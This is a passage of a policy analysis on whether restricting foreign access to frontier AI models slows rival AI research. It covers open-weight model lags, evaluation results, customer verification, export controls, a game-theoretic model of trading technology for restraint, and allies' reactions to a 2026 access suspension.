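Estimates of the gap since late 2025 cover roughly that range. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version limited to cyber security. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two government bodies have run their own tests, CAISI (2026) in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

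| Date | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open models, general index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
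| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

Part of the difference is timing. Raschka counts the days from when the first closed model with at least the same score went on sale to when an open model's weights became public. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the gap was 93 days. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model had improved on it, the gap would have grown to more than six months by early November, before K3.1 Pro cut it to two. Whether a fixed four-month delay withholds anything can therefore change from one month to the next.

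The measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 and American models depends on the choice of tests. V4 matched American models that were about two months old in DeepSeek's own results. CAISI, which included unpublished tests, found it comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 nearly matched the best American model on competition mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of translating command-line programs into other languages. A developer can train towards published tests, either deliberately or by letting the questions slip into the training data. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them to make DeepSeek look bad.

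Like V4, other open models trail closed ones. A 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's research overview *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of working out furniture assembly from photographs. But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), as judged by developers' votes. A delay of a few months could therefore withhold a good deal from somebody porting old software, even if it withholds nothing from a web designer.

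### Longer tasks, larger gaps

A week after its launch, K3 did much worse than the best American models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the American models completed 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

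AISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. On 70 short cyber tasks it was about as good as models released four months earlier, but on the long simulated attacks it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model may also stall on a long attack because one step is too hard, not because it loses track of the plan.

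Hacking differs from AI research, but both involve long chains of steps in which a mistake can spoil the later ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test closer to research, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing experiments. The leading closed models did best at well-defined jobs like coding, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model attempted each task only once.

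Other evidence is more favourable to open models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of its long hacking tests. Closed models solved parts of the test in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to calculate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also finds that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. However, Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and METR has since estimated that the best models' horizons double every 3.6 months. It is therefore doubtful that open models are still catching up. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underrate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

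For a laboratory that wants agents to run experiments for days, substitutes probably lag the restricted service by closer to six to eight months than three. A delay of four or five months would then still withhold something from the laboratory, but very little from most other users. Substitutes lag even further behind the models used by the provider's own staff, who get new models before they go on sale.

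### Free to download, expensive to run

A laboratory that runs an open-weight model may have to use chips it would otherwise use for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, research speed scales with computing power to the power 0.45, so setting aside a quarter of its chips would slow the laboratory's research by about 12% (0.75^0.45 = 0.88), before counting any benefit from the model. With hosted access, the provider supplies the computing power. A hosted model that is no better than the open one therefore still helps a laboratory short of chips, and withholding it still slows the laboratory a little.

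The laboratory can avoid this cost by renting an open-weight model from a cloud company, often cheaply. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the laboratory then has to trust the cloud company with its code.

Ordinary businesses have different difficulties. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work and cost far less than American ones. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, which largely fits this view, only 17% complained that open models did not perform well enough. More named computing costs (27%), worries about security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). Projects using open models were also 12 percentage points less likely to reach production than those using closed ones.

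An AI laboratory's engineers are well placed to solve these problems, but a hospital's IT department often is not. A delay longer than the open-weight gap can therefore still harm the hospital, which would have preferred a slightly worse model that somebody else maintains. In this respect, such a delay does the most harm to the users the provider meant to serve.

### Another company's model

A recipient refused by one American company can try another. According to Mantell and Stewart, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index in October 2026 with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI found that eight points corresponded to about four months of progress in early 2026, so three points would be about six weeks. OpenAI or Anthropic could then have gained roughly six weeks at most by withholding its model from foreigners while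 Google kept selling to them.

Leads do change, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above October's leaders. At the same rate of progress, five points takes about two and a half months. Even then, a restriction by Anthropic alone would have delayed anybody willing to switch only briefly, and every competitor has a commercial reason to welcome the customers Anthropic turns away.

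All three companies are American, so a government order could cover them together. Open-weight models would then again be the best legal substitute for most recipients. A capability gate also needs coordination across companies, because a laboratory that triggers Anthropic's gate on AI development can take the task to any company that doesn't have such a gate.

### A country's own model

Countries without a leading AI company can build on model weights that others have published. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Starting from published weights lets a country skip the largest stage of training and spend its smaller budget on its own languages or on particular skills.

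Graylin and Rosenwasser connect such choices to American policy and regard two model releases as responses to US restrictions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic's models and advertised it as access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Training a model takes longer than a day or two, so the order can have influenced little more than the timing and the advertising. A longer-term effect on buyers who saw a service disappear in an evening is more plausible, though harder to measure.

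A national model of this kind protects a country against sudden withdrawal because the government holds a copy of the weights, but it doesn't make the country independent. ORF Middle East points out that the developers of open-weight models don't release their training data or methods, so a government can't rule out hidden flaws or biases. The country also relies on Alibaba to publish better weights. According to Mozilla, Switzerland went further: a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

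None of this constrains the Chinese laboratories much, because they make the best open-weight models themselves. They can use their in-house models instead, which may be better than any they have published. The open-weight gap is therefore a reasonable estimate of *G* for a laboratory in Brazil or India, but it may be too large for Alibaba or Moonshot.

### Who is the customer?

A recipient may also get the restricted model itself through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. To prevent this, a provider has to know who its customers are.

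Identity checks can establish some facts fairly reliably, such as whether a company exists, where it is registered, who pays the bill and whom it names as its owners. They reveal much less about who reads the model's answers or whose project the answers serve. An engineer in London with a British passport may work for a laboratory in another country. A subsidiary with real customers may still share its access with the parent company's researchers. A check at sign-up also goes out of date when the company changes owners.

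Registration doesn't settle which country controls a company. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. ORF Middle East reports that in April 2026 a Chinese government commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase on investment security grounds. A provider that checked only the company's address would have classed Manus as Singaporean, although the Chinese government still claimed authority over it.

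When access is resold, the provider's customer is the reseller, and the provider learns who the reseller's customers are only if the reseller collects that information and passes it on honestly. A provider can require this by contract and cut off resellers that don't comply. It can also watch for patterns of use, as Anthropic did with Alibaba. From these patterns, a provider can detect that many accounts work for one buyer, but usually only after the buyer has received a lot of answers.

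Imperfect identification can still slow a laboratory. Access through an intermediary costs more and may end at any moment, so it is poorly suited to experiments that run for weeks. The laboratory also has to send its code through a stranger, and SenseTime's purchase of other people's conversations with Claude shows that competitors can obtain such records. However, even brief access can have a lasting effect through distillation, which IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* describes as a partial way around export controls on chips.

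Strict checks also have an economic cost. A small clinic may lack the documents that a bank can produce in an hour, and a provider that had to investigate every customer in a country might stop selling there.

### Controls that weaken with time

The number of parties to watch tends to grow, even when policy stays the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains this with an economic model. In the model, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After somebody has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls because hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, including many that the controlling governments want to exclude.

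Suppose, for illustration, that reproducing a model costs $1 billion and that the cost halves every six months. After two years it would be about $60 million. A government that at first had to watch a handful of large companies and states might then have to watch hundreds of firms.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access gain governments a limited period, which can be longer if they choose forms of enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Identity checks on every customer seem poorly suited to that advice, since each new account adds work. A check built into a small number of data centres might suit it better.

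Sytsma would use the delay to build defences and to control what an attacker needs besides a model, because those things may stay scarce for longer. This works well for a biological weapon, which requires materials and equipment. A provider that wants to slow AI research has no equivalent of a vaccine to prepare during the delay. The closest equivalent to scarce materials is the chips used for training and experiments, which is a reason to expect export controls on hardware to outlast restrictions on any particular model.

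### If the open releases stop

The case against long restrictions depends on somebody continuing to publish good models, which could stop. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that China is considering tighter controls on exporting its most advanced models. Alibaba has already kept some for its own service, and Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. But Moonshot later published the weights of both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

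Open models could also fall behind for lack of chips or money. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model. If AI keeps speeding up research at the companies with the most chips, the gap between open and closed models could widen without any change in policy. The gap has been fairly stable so far. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts it at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models, even though their developers have far smaller budgets.

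If all open releases stopped, recipients would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but an open model three months behind the frontier would be 15 months behind a year later. At the current pace, the best closed model could by then handle tasks about 18 times as long as the open one could. A six-month delay would then set recipients back the full six months, rather than the three months it sets them back when they can use an open model that is only three months behind.

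A Chinese ban alone would have a smaller effect, because American companies publish weights too. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. If Chinese releases had stopped before then, the best model a recipient could download would have been about six months behind instead of three. Delays of up to six months would then have had their full effect on most of the world. They would have affected the Chinese laboratories hardly more than before, because those laboratories would still have had their own models.

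## Would a state accept restricted access in exchange for restraint?

A state with no frontier laboratory would probably accept, because it gives up little by promising not to build one. For the same reason, the promise would be worth little to the provider. A state with a strong laboratory would be giving up its best protection against a cut-off in exchange for a service that the provider can end within hours. It would want something more permanent in return, such as research results, older model weights or chips.

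None of the access deals of 2025 and 2026 included limits on the recipient's own AI research, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from a mathematical model of a technology race and from allies' reactions when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026.

### A leader that shares and a laggard that stops

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leading state would share technology with a lagging one that gives up its own research in return. The full text is a preliminary draft, but GovAI's public abstract states the same main results.

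In the model, two states build up knowledge of "basic AI", meaning ordinary advances that are useful in themselves. At some point a further discovery produces "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research brings a fixed chance of a discovery and a separate chance of an accident that harms both states.
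2. Both states see the results. If one of them has reached the breakthrough, it gains a fixed amount in every later round, and the other state loses a fixed amount.
3. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Suppose the leader knows *A* discoveries, the laggard knows *B* of them, and each is worth α per round. Then, in each round,

leader's benefit = α(*A* − *B*) + α*B*/2

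laggard's benefit = α*B*/2

The leader gets the full value of discoveries only it knows, and the two states split the value of discoveries they both know. Sharing a discovery reduces the leader's payoff by α/2 in every later round, so the leader needs a good reason to share.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both are free to race. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research might have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. In other models, sharing can draw a laggard into a race by narrowing the gap, but here the gap never narrows while both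 sides keep to the deal.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

If ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind, because it then has little reason to do research anyway. If the benefits are larger, the laggard will always want to do research unless it gets technology from the leader, and the leader may share only if it is afraid of losing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 per round, so sharing one costs the leader 0.45. The winner of the race gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. Only one gap then allows a deal:

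| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers to race | Race |

If the harm from losing the race is only 1 instead of 4, no gap between the two states allows a deal. The laggard would stop however far behind it was, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share. So greater harm from losing can make a deal easier. More valuable ordinary advances make a deal harder because they give both states more reason to break it, and if those advances are valuable enough, no gap allows a deal.

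Nobody knows how many months of work in a real laboratory a gap of two discoveries represents. For an agreement, Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. This applies a delay rule to knowledge instead of to the use of a model. With a one-year delay, the laggard would receive in December 2026 everything the leader had found by December 2025.

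But the gap in the model is measured in discoveries. A fixed delay on sharing research, like one on access to AI models, withholds more as progress speeds up, so the gap could grow until the leader had no reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager also suggest a schedule of technical milestones, which would avoid this.

The laggard might also cheat by doing research in secret, but Stafford and Trager find that some deals hold even if the leader can't detect this at all. When the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or severe, secret research isn't worth the expense to a laggard that is getting technology for free. They still think a real agreement would often need some way to catch large-scale cheating.

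### Why sharing can work when payment fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep doing research. Regular payments can also fail, because the gap grows while the laggard stays out.

Suppose the gap grows by one discovery a year, and a laggard that is five discoveries behind would stop racing even without payment. Once the gap reaches five, the leader stops paying, because no race will follow. The laggard expects this and starts racing when the gap is four, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that, so it stops paying when the gap is three. By the same reasoning, neither side would agree to the deal in the first place.

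If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays constant. The laggard would be no further behind in the tenth year than in the first and could still start racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

In some versions of the model, both sharing and payment work, and in others only payment does. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. AI in late 2026 fits the first condition much better than the second. In November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. A laggard that expected the race to end so soon could not expect many years of shared technology.

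### The nuclear treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban passing weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the revised draft in June 1968.

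Stafford and Trager think the nuclear case fell within their middle range. The nuclear powers made concessions because several countries could have built a bomb within about a decade, and most of the others were far enough from building one that help with nuclear energy was worth having. About 40 countries can develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

The paper also reports evidence against this reading. One historian denies that the treaty was meant as a trade. Some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances and security guarantees also mattered. In a later paper, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell whether non-proliferation would be more feasible for AI than an agreement based on verification or an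 international monopoly.

### What the recipient keeps after a cut-off

States received equipment and knowledge under the nuclear treaty, but a restricted tier provides neither. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access only in a footnote, as another way for the leader to compensate the laggard, by letting it use the technology through an API without learning how it works. In their terms, a restricted tier is a form of compensation, and the recipient has the same reason to worry about what happens when its gap with the leader grows.

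| What the provider offers | What the recipient keeps if the deal ends | How much it helps to restart AI research |
|---|---|---|
| All research up to a certain date | All of it | A great deal |
| Older model weights to download | The model, without upgrades | Somewhat |
| Delayed hosted access, including help with AI research | Work already done with the model | A little, but further help stops at once |
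| Hosted access without help on AI development | Software and savings from ordinary use | Hardly at all |

The last of these offers suits the provider best and gives the recipient the least reason to trust it. Suppose a country closes its laboratory and relies on such a service for ten years. Its researchers move to other jobs, its chips go out of date and the provider's lead grows. The provider could then double the price or withdraw the service without starting a race. A country that foresaw this would keep its laboratory running.

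One reason to be less pessimistic is that the leader in the model loses by paying, while a company that sells hosted access earns money from it. The company therefore has no reason to drop a customer merely because that customer is no longer a threat. But Washington, not Anthropic, ordered the June suspension, and when chips are scarce, computing capacity used to serve foreign customers is unavailable to domestic ones.

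The recipient can also download open-weight models. If the provider cut off its access, it could restart its research with a model only some months behind. So good open-weight models make a restricted-access deal safer to sign, but they also make the access less valuable.

A provider could also reserve the right to stop upgrades while guaranteeing the version already in use, perhaps by placing a copy in a secure data centre in the recipient's country. This resembles Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the leader can stop sharing new discoveries but can't take back old ones. A recipient that broke its promise would lose its place near the frontier, but its hospitals could keep using the model they already had.

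Other proposals offer something more durable than a hosted service. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting only states with certified regulation import advanced chips, which keep working after a dispute. A LawAI commentary goes further, noting that copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader that shared each new one would let its rival catch up instantly, leaving neither with a reason to race. That would work only if the leader handed over the model itself, giving up both its lead and its control over misuse.

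### How allies reacted to the June order

European politicians were worried about depending on American AI even before the June order showed that access could be restricted. On 19 May 2026, the European Parliament's main groups called for investment in European alternatives to Mythos and GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), a statement issued by the Parliament's liberal group three days after the order, condemned the restriction and called for faster investment in research and computing capacity.

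The reaction crossed party lines. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians who called for AI sovereignty, from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, to Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders on the far right. The think tank CEPA quotes Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament formerly of Meta, as saying that Europe could not keep relying on access "that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

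The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European experts wanted massive joint investment in AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

Governments mostly chose access. In late June, about two weeks after the order, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and AI, although France had at first opposed joining. In July the European Commission presented a plan for AI and cyber security. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models. So allies will accept access on terms they dislike, at least while they have nothing better. It is much less certain that they would also promise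 to stop building their own models, since many of them responded to the order by demanding more domestic models.

Allies also had reason to doubt how long any American promise would last. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after announcing it and lifted the June controls in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile. The White House reversed itself again in October, dropping its block on British officials testing advanced American models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). These reversals restored access, which allies welcomed, but a country that closed its laboratory would need to trust American policy for many years.

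### Building their own

The most ambitious response to restricted access is to build a frontier model without the United States. One estimate from June 2026 puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. The project would need roughly three million advanced American chips, and its engineers would want American coding agents, but Washington could refuse to supply either.

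In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers such projects a mistake because they would fail slowly, using up money and political attention that governments need to secure imports. Leicht would keep a developer like France's Mistral, which is some way behind the frontier, as a shared fallback in case access is cut off.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a course between the two, in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool their efforts on AI for factories, robots and critical infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant. They would still depend on foreign AI, but the plan is meant to prevent that dependence from becoming "subordination". Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The EU's current programme for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. Japan's project, Noetra, is planned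 to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American export policy.

These plans show that an ally that gave up training large models would lose its fallback and much of its bargaining power. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad, 2026) argues that Europe's future choices depend on the capacities it builds now. On that view, Europe would find restraint hardest to reverse when it wanted to do so.

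### Data centres in exchange for access

Some countries could trade computing capacity for access. They would build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. A company with billions of dollars committed there would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

How much protection this gives depends on who owns the chips. If an American company owns them, the host can threaten little more than to cut off the electricity, which would hurt both sides. If the host owns them, it could use them to run open-weight models or train its own after losing access to the provider's models. That would preserve its threat to resume racing, as shared technology does in Stafford and Trager's model. But a provider that wants to slow foreign AI research would be helping the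 recipient acquire chips, the resource foreign laboratories lack most.

Allies have other leverage, because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment, materials and memory that American chips depend on. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. Still, even if no ally threatened to withhold them, the United States would have to consider that risk before cutting allies off from frontier models.

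### Notice before withdrawal

In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council objected to the lack of notice in June and saw the suspension as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. A notice period would be one of the easiest things for a provider to offer. With six months' warning, a hospital could test a substitute and move its records system to it. A laboratory that had closed would need much longer to recover, so notice protects users better than it protects a country's ability to resume research.

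Leicht argues that governments should negotiate framework agreements with AI companies, because ordinary API terms are hard to enforce and can change at any time. The agreements would address three dangers. If the provider raises prices, the customer needs to be able to switch to another. Having several suppliers helps if one cuts supply during a chip shortage, since a country can't stockpile AI as it does oil. To prepare for a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure local infrastructure for national security uses, along with the fallback developer.

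A company can't guarantee what its government will do. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That is better than nothing, but a court case could easily outlast an 18-day suspension. A binding promise would have to come from the government that can issue the order.

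### Coercion and the case for an off switch

A country that depends on one provider may have to make concessions on matters unrelated to AI. CEPA warns that if Washington can grant or remove access at will, allies will scramble for places on its list of trusted partners. By July, the White House was judging partners by how they could help America win the AI race, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios story.

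Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, as an example of what such pressure might look like. The letter said that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Asian model. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

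Poorer countries have even less leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing led by the United States or China to strengthen those two countries' control of the technology. They compare it to foreign aid used as soft power, and note that countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't get a fair share of the resulting medical products. They suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand both frontier AI and the means to develop it locally, which is almost the opposite of accepting access in exchange for restraint.

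The provider still has good reasons to keep the ability to cut off access. Researchers may find a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards after a model goes on sale, and a recipient might pass its access on to a third country. The provider would also need a way to enforce the bargain. If the recipient secretly resumed its research and the provider could not respond, the promise of restraint would mean little. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, the deal holds only because either side can end it.

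The two sides might compromise by limiting the grounds for cutting off access. RUSI accepts that tiers can be reasonable, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how a country with restricted access can appeal. An agreement could allow an emergency suspension of, for example, 30 days, after which the provider would have to show evidence to an independent panel or restore the service. The June suspension would have fitted within that limit, but a president who wanted to use access as a threat in a trade dispute would have to break the agreement openly.

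### States with a laboratory and states without

Most countries would give up little by promising not to train a frontier model, because they could not afford to train one. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real-world agreement could let the lagging side do related research that doesn't bring it too close to the breakthrough. Under such terms, a country could still adapt an open-weight model to its own languages. It might sign in exchange for lower prices or a guarantee of notice.

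The provider would gain some security from the deal, for instance if the country also agreed not to rent its data centres to another state's laboratory. But the deal would hardly slow AI development, and the provider would have no reason to offer much for a promise not to do something the country wasn't going to do. Small countries would have to rely on the provider's commercial interest or goodwill, or bargain as a group.

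The EU, Japan and South Korea have more to give up. None has a laboratory at the frontier, but together they might be able to build one, which gives the United States a reason to offer them good terms if it believes they would fund it. They could reasonably ask for the newest models, long notice and a guaranteed local copy. In return, they might agree to postpone a joint frontier project. A temporary promise would suit them better than a permanent one, because they could restart the project if the service got worse.

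China's restraint would matter most, but China seems very unlikely to accept restricted access in exchange for it. Chinese companies already make the best open-weight models, so delayed access to an American model would give them little. If they closed their laboratories, China would depend on the United States, a rival that has repeatedly restricted its access to chips.

Shared research would be a more serious offer, but Anthropic was unwilling even to let competitors read all of METR's evidence about its progress. If China fell further behind, it might be more willing to make a deal, but the United States would have less reason to offer one.
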